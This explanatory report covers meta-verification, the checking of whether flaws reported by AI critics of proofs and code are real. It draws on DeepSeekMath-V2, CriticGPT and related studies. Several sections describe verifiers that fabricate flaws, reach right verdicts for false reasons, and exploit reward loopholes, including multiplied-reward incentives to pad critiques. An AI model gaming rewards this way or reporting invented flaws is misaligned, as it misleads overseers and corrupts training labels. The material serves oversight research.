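# Meta-verification: checking whether the flaws an AI critic reports are real

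## What is meta-verification, and why does a critique need checking?

Meta-verification means checking whether the flaws an AI model reports in a piece of work are real. The model reads a proof, a program or some other output and lists what is wrong with it. Each listed flaw is then checked against the work. This is needed because language models sometimes report flaws that do not exist. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a paper on mathematical proof from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced the term, although people had been doing this kind of checking for some time.

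The model that first reads the work is called the verifier, or critic. It is usually a general language model prompted or further trained to find faults, and it may be the same model that produced the work. Verifiers matter most where there is no answer key. For example, a proof has no final number to compare with a known answer, and a program can pass all its tests and still have a security hole.

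A critique is the verifier's written analysis, together with a verdict ("this proof is wrong") or a score. For instance, Shao and colleagues' verifier gives a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic is sound but it has minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if it has a fatal error or a critical gap.

A claimed flaw is one specific defect that the critique attributes to the work, such as "step 3 divides by zero". A critique may contain none of these or a dozen. It is natural to check each claim separately, because a critique with several claims is often partly true and partly false. *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses even smaller units. GPT-4 split critiques into the smallest statements that carry information on their own, then judged whether each was factual. It agreed with human labels a little under 90% of the time, about as often as a person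 doing the same task. The material was question answering, summaries and short reasoning problems, all much easier to check than a long proof.

Many verifiers are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an output, a scoring procedure gives the output a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model, called a reward model, that has learned to predict which outputs people prefer. Training improves only what the reward measures. If the reward depends only on the verdict, a verifier can claim any flaws at all without lowering its reward. Shao and colleagues added a second check because of this loophole.

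### A right verdict for a wrong reason

Take the statement that the sum of two odd integers is even, and suppose that a model offers this (invented) proof:

> Step 1. Let *a* and *b* be odd integers. Then *a* = 2*k* + 1 and *b* = 2*k* + 1 for some integer *k*.
>
> Step 2. Therefore *a* + *b* = 4*k* + 2.
>
> Step 3. Since 4*k* + 2 = 2(2*k* + 1), the sum is even.

The statement is true and the proof is not valid. Step 1 uses the same letter *k* for both numbers, which forces *a* and *b* to be equal. The argument covers 3 + 3 and 7 + 7 but never 3 + 7. (The repair is to write *b* = 2*m* + 1, which gives a sum of 2(*k* + *m* + 1).)

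Now suppose a verifier writes: "Step 3 is wrong, because 4*k* + 2 does not factor as 2(2*k* + 1). The proof is invalid." The verdict is correct, but the reason is false, since 2(2*k* + 1) equals 4*k* + 2. The critique also fails to mention the real problem, which is in step 1. It would still count as a success if it were graded only on whether its verdict matches an expert's. But someone who used it to fix the proof would rewrite a correct line and leave the problem in step 1 unfixed.

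The complaint about factoring is a fabricated flaw, a claimed flaw that does not exist in the work. Many papers call it a hallucinated issue or a hallucinated bug. The reused *k* is a missed flaw, a real defect that the critique does not mention. A second check can introduce another error. If a better verifier reported the reused *k*, but the meta-verifier (the model or procedure doing the second check) rejected the report on the ground that *k* was arbitrary anyway, the reused *k* would be a dismissed flaw, a real defect that was reported but then rejected.

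A critic may also raise nitpicks, such as complaining that the proof never defines "even", which is true but helps nobody. OpenAI's announcement of a code critic, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), describes nitpicks as "small complaints that are unhelpful". At least in mathematics, there is no sharp line between a nitpick and a real flaw. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, remark that what one reader sees as a minor gap another may see as a concise argument. Whether a complaint is a nitpick therefore depends on how much rigour the reader wants, but the factoring complaint is false under any standard.

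Two ratios summarise how good a critique's claims are:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{claimed flaws that are real}}{\text{all claimed flaws}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{real flaws that the critique claims}}{\text{all real flaws}}$$

The factoring critique scores zero on both precision and recall, even though its verdict is correct. A critique that included both the factoring complaint and the reused *k* would have a precision of one half and a recall of one. Precision alone is a poor target because a verifier can avoid fabricating flaws by never reporting any.

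Precision and recall also have to be measured differently. Precision can be measured by checking each of the critic's claims, but measuring recall requires knowing every flaw in advance. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study that ran an AI checker over published AI papers, measured precision by having people review all 316 mistakes the checker had flagged in 60 papers. To measure recall, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers and counted how many the checker found. This gave them a known list of mistakes, but planted mistakes may not resemble natural ones.

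AI critics often reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, collected 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level and had experts mark the errors in each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. When the grading also covered how well its reasons matched the experts', its score on those proofs fell to 55.1. The average drop over eleven models was 12.3 points. A rejection with badly matching reasons still earns half credit, so the lower score is not quite a percentage of proofs, and the share of invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 rejected on poor grounds could be anything up to twice its 18.2-point drop. The grading also deducts credit for missing a lesser error, so the score doesn't separate fabricated flaws from missed ones.

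### Two opposite meanings of "false positive"

The literature has no common vocabulary for these errors, and "false positive" is the most confusing term because its meaning depends on which result counts as positive. If "positive" means that the proof is valid, a false positive is an invalid proof that the verifier accepts. Shao and colleagues use the phrase this way when they write that models trained only on final answers have high false-positive rates as proof checkers. Huang and Yang's usage is consistent with this, since they call a claimed error that is not an error a "false negative".

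If "positive" means that the verifier found something, as with a medical test, a false positive is a fabricated flaw. *ScalePRM* (2025), a method for training models that check mathematics step by step, uses the term this way, and its prompt defines false positives as correct steps marked "incorrect". In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) likewise count unfounded objections to scientific papers as false positives. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of doing economic theory with AI agents, uses the same sense but also includes demands for unnecessary generality, which are closer to nitpicks. Kong and colleagues use both senses in one paper. In their error analysis, false positives are invalid proofs that a verifier accepted, but in the prompt for their meta-verifier, they are claimed flaws that the expert annotation does not support.

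This report describes single claims as "fabricated", "missed" or "dismissed". For verdicts on whole proofs, it uses TPR for the share of valid proofs that the verifier accepts and TNR for the share of invalid proofs that it rejects. It does not use the terms "false positive" or "false negative".

### CriticGPT: catching more and inventing more

OpenAI ran into the problem on a large scale with CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4 and trained to point out problems in code that ChatGPT had written (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). It was meant to help paid contractors, whose ratings were used to train ChatGPT, catch bugs they were overlooking. To get code with known flaws, the researchers asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one as if they had just caught it in code review. The contractors then compared several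 critiques of the altered code without knowing who or what had written them.

McAleese and colleagues had contractors rate several qualities of each critique separately. A single score would hide the difference between a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim and one that contains two minor quibbles and nothing untrue. On scales from 1 to 7, contractors rated whether the critique included the known bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it had at least one nitpick, and whether it had at least one "fake problem", the form's name for a hallucinated bug. They also answered questions about conciseness and overall quality. Contractors agreed with one another much more about the known bug than about matters such as nitpicks, as one would expect, since they had a written description of the bug but no similar reference for what counts as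 a nitpick.

The separate ratings showed that critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain something spurious. Likewise, models that hallucinated bugs more often also caught more real ones. A long enough list of complaints will include a real flaw, so a high catch rate is weak evidence of a critic's quality unless we also know how many complaints it made.

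The team's answer was a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, which lets the user choose a point on this trade-off without retraining the critic. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quoted passage of code, a "highlight". The procedure forces the model to open a new highlight, samples four ways of continuing, keeps the two with the best reward-model scores, and forces another highlight from each. After four rounds it has 28 critiques of various lengths, and it picks the one with the highest value of

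$$\text{reward-model score} + \text{length modifier} \times \text{number of highlights}.$$

Suppose a critique with two highlights has a reward-model score of 1.0 and a critique with five highlights has a score of 0.4. With a length modifier of 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique scores higher. With a modifier of 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so the long one does. In the experiments, four settings of the modifier gave critiques with about two, three, four and five highlights on average. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting was best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have required a complete round of data collection and training at each one, which was too expensive.

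This search doesn't check whether a particular comment is true. The reward model predicts how well people would like the critique as a whole, so a critique can score well even if one of its comments is false. The contractors, who could run the code and look things up, did the meta-verification by hand, claim by claim. In one arm of the study, they wrote their own critiques starting from CriticGPT's draft. They commonly deleted some of its comments and less often added new ones.

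Contractors working alone had the lowest rate of hallucinated problems and nitpicks, followed by contractors with CriticGPT, CriticGPT alone, and ChatGPT with a prompt. The mixed teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone. For a given level of comprehensiveness, they also made fewer spurious claims than the models did at any length setting. A person who looks at each comment can remove mainly the fabricated flaws, whereas shortening a critique removes real ones as well.

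These GPT-4-era models were superseded long ago, and their error rates are only of historical interest, but AI reviewers still fabricate flaws. Zubeldia and colleagues ran twelve AI review systems on unaltered copies of 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. The rate of unfounded objections was below 10% for most of the systems, and objections to the mathematics were the main source. Reviews can also get simple facts wrong. *PremiseCheck* (2026), which presents a method for fact-checking peer reviews, describes a review that faulted a paper for not summarizing its takeaways; the paper's authors replied that every experiment section ended with a summary. In that study's reviews of language-processing papers, 4.8% of the comments contained a factual error.

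Between CriticGPT and DeepSeek's paper, models took over from people the task of deleting false issues from critiques. Huang and Yang built a system to solve the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. In it, a verifier writes a "bug report" on a proof, and an optional next step reviews the report and deletes any issue that isn't real. The system solved five of the six problems with each of three different models. Huang and Yang offer only qualitative observations about their verifier, so it is unknown how much the review step contributed.

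### What a fabricated flaw costs

In a system like Huang and Yang's, the bug report goes back to the model that wrote the proof, and the model revises. If a reported flaw is fabricated, the model at best wastes a round of revision and at worst damages a part of the proof that was right. In a small test in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 abandoned a correct answer in four of twenty cases when asked only "Are you sure?" Because the sample was small and the question claimed no flaw, the test shows that the danger exists but reveals little about its size. Critiques aimed at the structure of the reasoning did less harm in the same test. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) tracked answers through repeated rounds of critique and revision and found that revisions continued to fix wrong answers, while changes from right to wrong stayed limited. As a precaution, Huang and Yang tell the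 solving model to question each item in the report and, where it disagrees, to reword the proof so that the misunderstanding does not recur.

When a critique decides whether work is accepted, a mistaken critique can cause valid work to be rejected. In the benchmark of Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 95 valid proofs, about a fifth of the valid ones, and 94 of those rejections were due to excessive strictness. The model treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations and harmless choices of notation as substantive errors. Few of these complaints were fabricated, as the factoring complaint was. Most described something that was really in the proof but didn't matter. A second check that tests only whether the reported defect exists would confirm it and leave the rejection in place, so the check must also assess how serious the defect is.

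If a person does the sorting, it takes their time and attention. *Theorist Toolbox* treats every objection from its verifier as a lead to follow up, and acknowledges that the human sorting is a possible point of failure that nobody measured.

Fabricated flaws do their most lasting damage to training data. OpenAI acknowledged that its trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing problems that CriticGPT had hallucinated, and McAleese and colleagues worried that a critic's consistent biases could enter the labels and degrade the models trained on them. The risk is greater without human annotators, as in the last two rounds of DeepSeekMath-V2's training, when verifiers and meta-verifiers labelled the new proofs. If they accept a fabricated flaw, they label a valid proof as defective, and the next verifier is trained on that label.

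## How does a second model decide whether a claimed flaw is real?

Shao and colleagues published the full instructions for their meta-verifier. The model receives the problem, the proof and the verifier's critique, but no reference solution or expert opinion. It also receives the verifier's grading rules, because what counts as a flaw depends partly on them, and a warning that these rules are not its own. For example, the rules deny full marks to a proof that cites a result from a paper without proving it, so a complaint about an unproved citation is correct, even though many mathematicians would accept the citation.

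The meta-verifier judges only whether the critique is reasonable. It does not have to solve the problem or decide whether the proof is right. It also does not check praise, so if the verifier wrongly calls a broken step correct, the meta-verifier ignores the remark, and a critique that reports no flaws passes.

The meta-verifier first checks the critique's description of the proof against the proof itself. Verifiers usually paraphrase a step before criticizing it ("in step 2 the proof assumes that *n* is even"), and the paraphrase can be wrong. The grading rules have no separate category for misreadings, but a claimed flaw that rests on one will fail the next check.

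The next check is defect analysis, which Shao and colleagues call the most important part. For each claimed flaw, the meta-verifier checks whether the flaw exists and whether the verifier's analysis of it is accurate. Both checks are necessary because a verifier can flag a faulty step for the wrong reason. In the earlier proof that the sum of two odd integers is even, step 1 wrongly uses the same *k* when it writes both integers as 2*k* + 1. A verifier could flag that step but claim that some odd integers do not have the form 2*k* + 1, which is false.

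The meta-verifier also checks whether the critique's wording is accurate and whether the verifier's score matches how serious the flaws are. If a verifier finds one small omission and scores the proof 0, the flaw is real but the score is too low. Checking the score helps catch the over-strict rejections described earlier, in which the complaint was true but didn't matter.

The meta-verifier then grades the whole critique 0, 0.5 or 1. If any claimed flaw is unreasonable, only the defect analysis counts: the grade is 0 when all the claimed flaws are unreasonable and 0.5 when some are. If every claimed flaw holds up, the wording and the score decide. An error in either brings the grade down to 0.5, and otherwise it is 1. Here is how the rules apply to some possible critiques of the odd-integers proof:

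| Claimed flaws | Verifier's score for the proof | Meta-verifier's grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 factors wrongly | 0 | 0 | The only claimed flaw is fabricated |
| Step 3 factors wrongly; step 1 reuses *k* | 0 | 0.5 | One of the two claimed flaws is fabricated |
| Step 1 reuses *k* | 1 | 0.5 | The flaw is real, but the score ignores it |
| Step 1 reuses *k* | 0 | 1 | The flaw is real and the score fits |

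The last row is debatable. The proof covers only the case where the two integers are equal, which looks like a severe omission, but a lenient grader might treat the repeated letter as a slip of notation and give the proof 0.5. The precision of the score check is limited by how clear the distinction is between minor and fatal errors.

The scale is coarse. A critique with one fabricated flaw among ten gets 0.5, as does one with nine fabricated flaws among ten, or one with no fabricated flaws but a wrong score. That may be good enough for a training reward, but a reader can't use it to decide which claims to believe. *CAPE* (2025), a framework that combines rule-based checks with learned verifiers, uses a meta-verifier that scores each reported issue separately against the output. It keeps only the issues that score above a threshold.

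### Training the meta-verifier

Shao and colleagues trained the second model as well as prompting it. They began with a verifier they had trained only to use the right format and match experts' scores. Mathematical experts then graded this verifier's critiques under the rubric just described. Each training example consisted of a problem, a proof, a critique and the expert's grade for the critique, *ms*.

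During training, the meta-verifier reads the problem, the proof and the critique, summarises what is wrong with the critique, and gives its own grade, *ms′*. Its reward has the same structure as the first verifier's:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \left(1 - |ms' - ms|\right)$$

The format reward is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 otherwise. If the expert scored a critique 0, the meta-verifier gets 1 for answering 0, 0.5 for answering 0.5, and 0 for answering 1.

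This reward depends on the grade and not on the reasons for it. For the critique in the table that makes both claims, a meta-verifier that confirmed the factoring complaint and dismissed the reused *k* would be wrong about both, but it would still give a grade of 0.5 and receive the full reward. Shao and colleagues introduced meta-verification to close this kind of gap in the verifier's training, but the meta-verifier's training has the same gap. It is hard to tell how much this matters in practice, because they don't report how many critiques the experts graded or how often the trained meta-verifier agreed with experts on new ones.

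The critic can also serve as the second model. Shao and colleagues later trained a single model on both tasks, so that it could write critiques under one prompt and check them under another.

### Checking a critique against an expert's answer

Meta-verification is much easier when the model is told what is wrong with the proof. Kong and colleagues took this approach in July 2026, using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, without training it for the task. They gave it the same inputs as DeepSeek's meta-verifier (the problem, the proof and the critique), plus an expert's annotation of the proof. They instructed it to treat the annotation as the truth and not to re-grade the proof.

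An annotation contains a written comment, the number of the step with the first fatal error, and the numbers of any earlier steps with recoverable errors. A fatal error breaks the whole argument, whereas a recoverable one is local and a small correction would fix it. The experts read each proof through instead of stopping at the first mistake, because model-written proofs often contain a trivial slip some way before the fatal error.

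A claimed flaw counts as correct if it names a step that the expert marked, gives essentially the same reason, and has support in the proof's text. Other claims normally count as fabricated. But the experts didn't have to annotate steps after the first fatal error, so a claim about those steps counts against the verifier only if the proof's text doesn't support it.

One of the published examples is a proof that, among all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. The proof shows that any shortest curve would have to be a circle, but in step 9 it concludes that the circle is the shortest without having shown that a shortest curve exists. The expert marked this error as fatal and marked another, in step 5, as recoverable because the proof mixes two sign conventions there. A verifier gets 1.0 if it reports both errors for the right reasons and reports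 no spurious ones, 0.75 if it finds the error in step 9 but misses the one in step 5, 0.5 if it rejects the proof only because of the sign conventions, and 0 if it accepts the proof.

Kong and colleagues' check penalises missed flaws, which DeepSeek's does not. Suppose a verifier reported only the sign error and scored the proof 0.5. That critique would earn full marks under DeepSeek's rubric, since the one flaw it claims is real and its score fits a minor error. It would earn half marks under Kong and colleagues' scheme because it missed a flaw.

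Kong and colleagues report that their meta-verifier agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time, but they describe the task as relatively straightforward "given expert ground truth". If the expert and the verifier both accept a proof, the grade is automatically 1.0, and if only one accepts it, the grade is automatically 0. The meta-verifier has to compare their reasons only when both reject the proof.

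The same model does far worse without the annotation. When Kong and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as an ordinary verifier, it accepted 95.2% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38.7% of the invalid ones, and its score on the invalid proofs fell to 32.0 when its reasons were also graded. DeepSeek's meta-verifier falls between these two cases, because it is given the location of the alleged flaw but not whether the flaw is real. Kong and colleagues did not test gpt-oss-120b this way, so the 96.7% does not measure the accuracy of a check without an answer key.

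Using the annotation as the truth also means that the meta-verifier must count a real flaw as fabricated if the expert overlooked it. Kong and colleagues reduced this risk by showing the annotators several model-written assessments of each proof, with instructions not to trust them by default. The larger limitation is that an expert must annotate every proof first, so the method suits benchmarks and training sets but can't screen critiques of a proof that no expert has read.

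### Reviewing a bug report with a prompt alone

Huang and Yang's olympiad system uses a single general model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write the proof and verify it, without expert annotations or a specially trained checker. The verifier must quote the phrase or equation where each issue occurs and classify the issue as a critical error (a false statement or logical fallacy) or a justification gap (a step whose conclusion may be right but whose argument is incomplete). An optional review then removes false items from the list without assigning a grade.

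The paper gives the full prompts for solving and verifying but describes the review only briefly. Huang and Yang's observations suggest what the review has to remove. When the verifier reported a critical error, the passage almost always needed some revision, even if the error turned out not to be critical. The doubtful items were more often justification gaps, some of them so close to trivial that mathematicians wouldn't regard them as gaps. If that is typical, the review involves deciding how much detail a proof needs more than catching invented flaws such as the factoring complaint.

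Wrongly deleting a real flaw from a report would keep it from reaching the solving model for at least one round. The system partly protects against this by running the verifier again after each revision, since a later report may include the same flaw.

### Is checking a critique easier than writing one?

Meta-verification assumes that the second check is more reliable than the first. A model prone to seeing flaws that aren't there could also confirm them. Shao and colleagues argue that reviewing a flaw someone has already named is easier than finding one from scratch, and that language models need fewer examples to learn to do it. They came to this view while using their verifier's critiques to help human annotators. But they don't report how accurately one model does each task, or how quickly it learns each.

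Checking a reported flaw should be easier than finding one, because there is less to examine. Finding the mistake in the odd-integers proof means considering every line and every way it could be wrong, while checking the claim that step 1 uses *k* for two different numbers means reading one line. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) makes the same assumption, giving the example that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding one. One of the paper's test problems is to choose true or false for each variable in a long logical formula so that every clause is true. Each clause involves only three variables, so if a critic names a clause that fails, checking the claim means looking up three values, however long the formula is. Saunders and colleagues chose such problems partly because critiques of them are easy to evaluate,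 so this example is not evidence about critiques in general.

In proofs, dismissing a fabricated flaw can be harder than confirming a real one. A real flaw often comes with short evidence, such as a counterexample or a sum that doesn't add up, but a fabricated flaw may have no short refutation. If a verifier complains that an inequality "does not follow" from the lines above it, the meta-verifier has to supply the missing argument to dismiss the complaint, and in an olympiad proof that could be the hardest part of the problem. The case for the second check being easier is therefore weaker for rejecting fabricated flaws, which is the reason for having a meta-verifier. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty in their own work, that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

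The claim also relies on an older idea, that checking work is easier than producing it. For language models, the two are at least partly separate skills. In Kong and colleagues' tests, structural errors, such as leaving an argument incomplete, accounted for only 2 of GPT-5.5-xhigh's 94 failures when it wrote proofs. But when it verified proofs it hadn't written, it accepted 25 invalid ones that contained such errors.

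### Evidence from people and models judging critiques

Saunders and colleagues have some evidence that people can check flaws more easily than they can find them. They asked paid labelers to list everything wrong with summaries of particular aspects of a text. Some labelers worked alone, and others saw up to eight model-written critiques that they could adopt, edit or ignore. Some of the summaries contained a hard-to-spot flaw that another labeler had planted. Labelers who saw the critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those working alone, and took about as long.

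Assistance did not make the labelers noticeably less accurate. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted labelers' critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted labelers' critiques. The labelers evidently screened the model's suggestions about as well as their own ideas. But these judges, who knew the summaries well, still found more than a quarter of the critiques invalid, so human screening was far from perfect even on short texts.

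Another of their results is less encouraging. When labelers compared critiques, they agreed with each other about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared the summaries themselves. If critiques were much easier to judge, one would expect more agreement. The comparison is rough, though, because the labelers ranked critiques by helpfulness, and two people can agree that both flaws exist but disagree about which matters more.

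Saunders and colleagues also trained a model to do the checking. Given a text, a question, an answer and a critique, it predicted whether a person would call the critique valid and helpful. Its score was the probability that it assigned to "yes", as a share of the two possible answers:

$$\text{helpfulness score} = \frac{\Pr[\text{Yes}]}{\Pr[\text{Yes}] + \Pr[\text{No}]}$$

In one published sample, a summary had "principals" where it should have had "principles". The model gave a score of 0.70 to a critique that pointed this out and 0.13 to one that recommended adding an "l". The human labels matched the model's judgment in both cases.

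The researchers tested whether such scores could separate good work from bad, using pairs of summaries written for the same question, one honest and one deliberately misleading. In one method, the model directly judged how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. In the other, it wrote several critiques of each summary, and the researchers used the highest helpfulness score among them as evidence of a flaw. The second method improved with more critiques, but it never did as well as direct judgment and seemed to be levelling off below it.

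This result is evidence against replacing a verdict with a set of checked critiques, but weaker evidence about the checking itself. If none of the critiques mentioned the planted flaw, the checker had no chance to confirm it. The helpfulness score may also have favoured nitpicks like the spelling complaint, which can apply to an honest summary as easily as a misleading one. Saunders and colleagues expected models much larger than their 2022 one to judge helpfulness easily.

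The training data does not clearly support the idea that checking critiques takes fewer examples to learn. For summaries, the model was trained on about 42,000 labelled critiques and about 31,000 labels for whether a summary had a flaw. However, the comparison is uneven because the model was also trained on about 55,000 labels for whether answers on other tasks had flaws.

### Critiques of critiques

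Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, directly tested whether critiquing a critique is easier than critiquing an answer. They recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees and gave them five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions, covering mathematics, English and Chinese reading, logic and visual puzzles. In the first stage, participants answered the questions and explained their reasoning. In the second, other participants read two of those answers, criticised them and gave their own answer. In the third, participants read two of the critiques and the answers being criticised, then gave their own answer.

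Accuracy rose at every stage in all five sets. On mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, it rose from 66.3% for plain answers to 82.5% for critiques and 90.6% for critiques of critiques. On the English reading test, the figures were 49.1%, 58.1% and 60.9%. People generally took no longer at the later stages and felt at least as confident.

These figures make the later stages look easier than they were, because each stage builds on the work of the one before. Someone judging two critiques can draw on two worked answers and two sets of comments. Wen and colleagues count this as five answers' worth of effort, so they also took majority votes among answers, and among critiques, with the same total effort. On the mathematics questions, voting raised accuracy to 81.8% for plain answers and 86.6% for critiques. Across the five sets, critiques of critiques beat the better of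 the two votes by 0 to 4 percentage points, which is fewer than three questions in a set of 64.

The experiment also counted participants as successful if they chose the right answer to the original question, whether or not they had judged any particular criticism correctly, so it did not measure meta-verification itself. Participants always compared two pieces of work, and Wen and colleagues suggest that people may do better at the later stages partly because comparing is easier than judging something on its own. DeepSeek's meta-verifier evaluates one critique at a time, with nothing to compare it with.

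The pattern was less regular when the same participants judged the work of AI models on harder questions. The models were two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and the questions came from a mathematics exam and an English exam. In three of the four combinations of model and exam, people were more accurate after reading the model's critiques than after reading only its answers. On the English exam, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 67.2% with the smaller model but fell from 67.2% to 64.1% with the larger one.

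The results were poorest when models did all the work, which is the case closest to meta-verification. Wen and colleagues tested Gemma2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B without any special training in critique. The table shows their accuracy on three sets of questions, counting only questions that the model sometimes got right but answered correctly less than 70% of the time:

| Questions | Gemma2: critique | Gemma2: critique of critiques | Qwen2.5: critique | Qwen2.5: critique of critiques |
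|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 26.1% | 26.9% | 34.6% | 35.2% |
| Expert-level science (GPQA) | 24.4% | 22.6% | 23.8% | 23.3% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 40.0% | 34.7% | 39.6% | 37.9% |

Moving from critiques to critiques of critiques improved results by less than one point in mathematics and worsened them in the other two subjects. The models tended to agree with their inputs. When both inputs were wrong, Qwen2.5 reached the right answer less than 2% of the time, both as a critic and as a critic of critiques. When one input was right and the other wrong, it did little better than chance, reaching the right answer 55.5% of the time as a critic and 55.7% as a critic of critiques.

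Both models are small and far behind current ones, so the numbers are out of date, but they still show that a model may check critiques poorly even when the task looks easier. Wen and colleagues concluded that models need training to check critiques, which DeepSeek's meta-verifier had. No one has measured whether that training made it better at judging a reported flaw than at finding one.

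## How does the check enter the critic's training?

DeepSeek first trained its verifier by rewarding only its scores, then added the meta-verifier's grade to the reward. To get proofs with known scores for the first stage, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems that asked for proofs and had a general DeepSeek model write solutions and revise them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1.

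During training, the verifier reads a proof, writes a critique and gives its own score, *s′*. If the experts' score is *s*, the reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This has the same form as the meta-verifier's reward, with scores for proofs in place of grades for critiques.

This formula doesn't include the critique's claims, which creates the loophole mentioned earlier. If the experts scored the odd-integers proof 0 and the verifier does too, the verifier earns the full reward even though its complaint about factoring is false. The loophole applies only to flawed proofs, because an invented flaw in a valid proof normally comes with a lower score, which reduces the reward.

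The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), reinforces such critiques. It samples several critiques of the same proof, compares each reward with the group's average, and makes the above-average critiques more likely. In a group of four critiques of the odd-integers proof, for example, one might report the reused *k*, one the invented factoring error, one both, and one no flaws, giving the proof a score of 1. Their rewards would be 1, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.75. The first three rewards are 0.25 above average, so training would reinforce the critique that reports only the invented error as strongly as the correct one.

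The best evidence that models drift in this direction comes from another task, choosing the better of two answers to a question. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the share of human judges' reasons that a model's own reasons matched. After training that rewarded only the choice, the share fell from 25.1% to 21.1%, and from 23.9% to 16.8% on creative writing. The model had switched to reasons that took little work. For example, the proportion that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. The study shows that reasons get worse when nothing rewards them. But these reasons were mostly empty rather than false, so it doesn't show how often a proof verifier would start inventing flaws.

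### Multiplying by the meta reward

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole by adding the meta-verifier's grade for the critique as a third factor:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

The factors are multiplied, so the reward is zero if any of them is zero. The table shows the reward for several critiques, assuming that the format is correct, the meta-verifier makes no mistakes, and each real flaw is as serious as the experts' score implies. The score reward is also what each critique would have earned under the old formula.

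| Experts' score | Flaws claimed | Verifier's score | Score reward | Meta reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One real | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | One invented | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | One real, one invented | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | None | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | One real | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | One real, one invented | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | None | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
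| 1 | One invented | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The four critiques of the odd-integers proof now earn 1, 0, 0.5 and 0, an average of 0.375. Training discourages the purely invented critique. It still slightly reinforces the critique with one real and one invented flaw, because its score of 0.5 is above the average. If the other three critiques were all correct, the average would be 0.875 and training would discourage the mixed one too. The pressure against partly false critiques therefore grows as the verifier improves.

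A smaller loophole remains in the fourth row. If a verifier gives a bad proof a score of 0 without naming any flaw, its critique contains nothing false. The meta-verifier's rules take off only half the grade, because a score of 0 doesn't fit a critique that names no flaws.

The rows for a proof scored 0.5 show how the reward treats doubtful claims. A verifier that reports no flaws and scores the proof 1 earns 0.5, the same as one that scores the proof correctly but reports one real flaw and one invented flaw. Suppose the verifier has noticed one possible small gap, which has a probability *p* of being real. If the proof is known to deserve 0.5, reporting the gap earns *p* on average and reporting nothing earns 0.5, so reporting gives a higher average reward only if the gap is more likely real than not.

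Usually the verifier doesn't know the proof's correct score. If the proof has no other flaws, the correct score is 0.5 if the gap is real and 1 if it isn't. The average reward for reporting the gap is still *p*, but the average reward for silence is now 0.5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 − *p*/2. Reporting is therefore better only when *p* is above two thirds, whereas the break-even point under the old reward was one half. The new reward thus discourages reporting doubtful minor gaps, but the break-even point for a suspected fatal flaw stays at one half.

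The reward also gives the verifier no incentive to list every flaw it finds. A critique earns the full reward once it identifies one real flaw and gives the right score. Adding a second real flaw doesn't increase the reward, and adding a doubtful one could halve it. This is a problem if another model will use the critique to repair the proof, because a short list leaves more flaws to fix in later rounds.

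However, a verifier whose individual claims are poor earns a higher reward by listing many of them. Suppose it can tell that a proof is fatally flawed, but each of its complaints has only a 20% chance of being real, independently of the others. One complaint earns 0.2 on average. Ten complaints earn about 0.45, because a list that long usually contains at least one real flaw, which is enough for a meta reward of 0.5. CriticGPT's long critiques caught more bugs for much the same reason. These calculations show what behaviour the formula rewards, but a trained model won't necessarily learn all of it.

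### Rewards that count missed flaws

Other teams have rewarded a critique according to how many of the real flaws it finds. This requires a list of those flaws for each training example, usually from a person.

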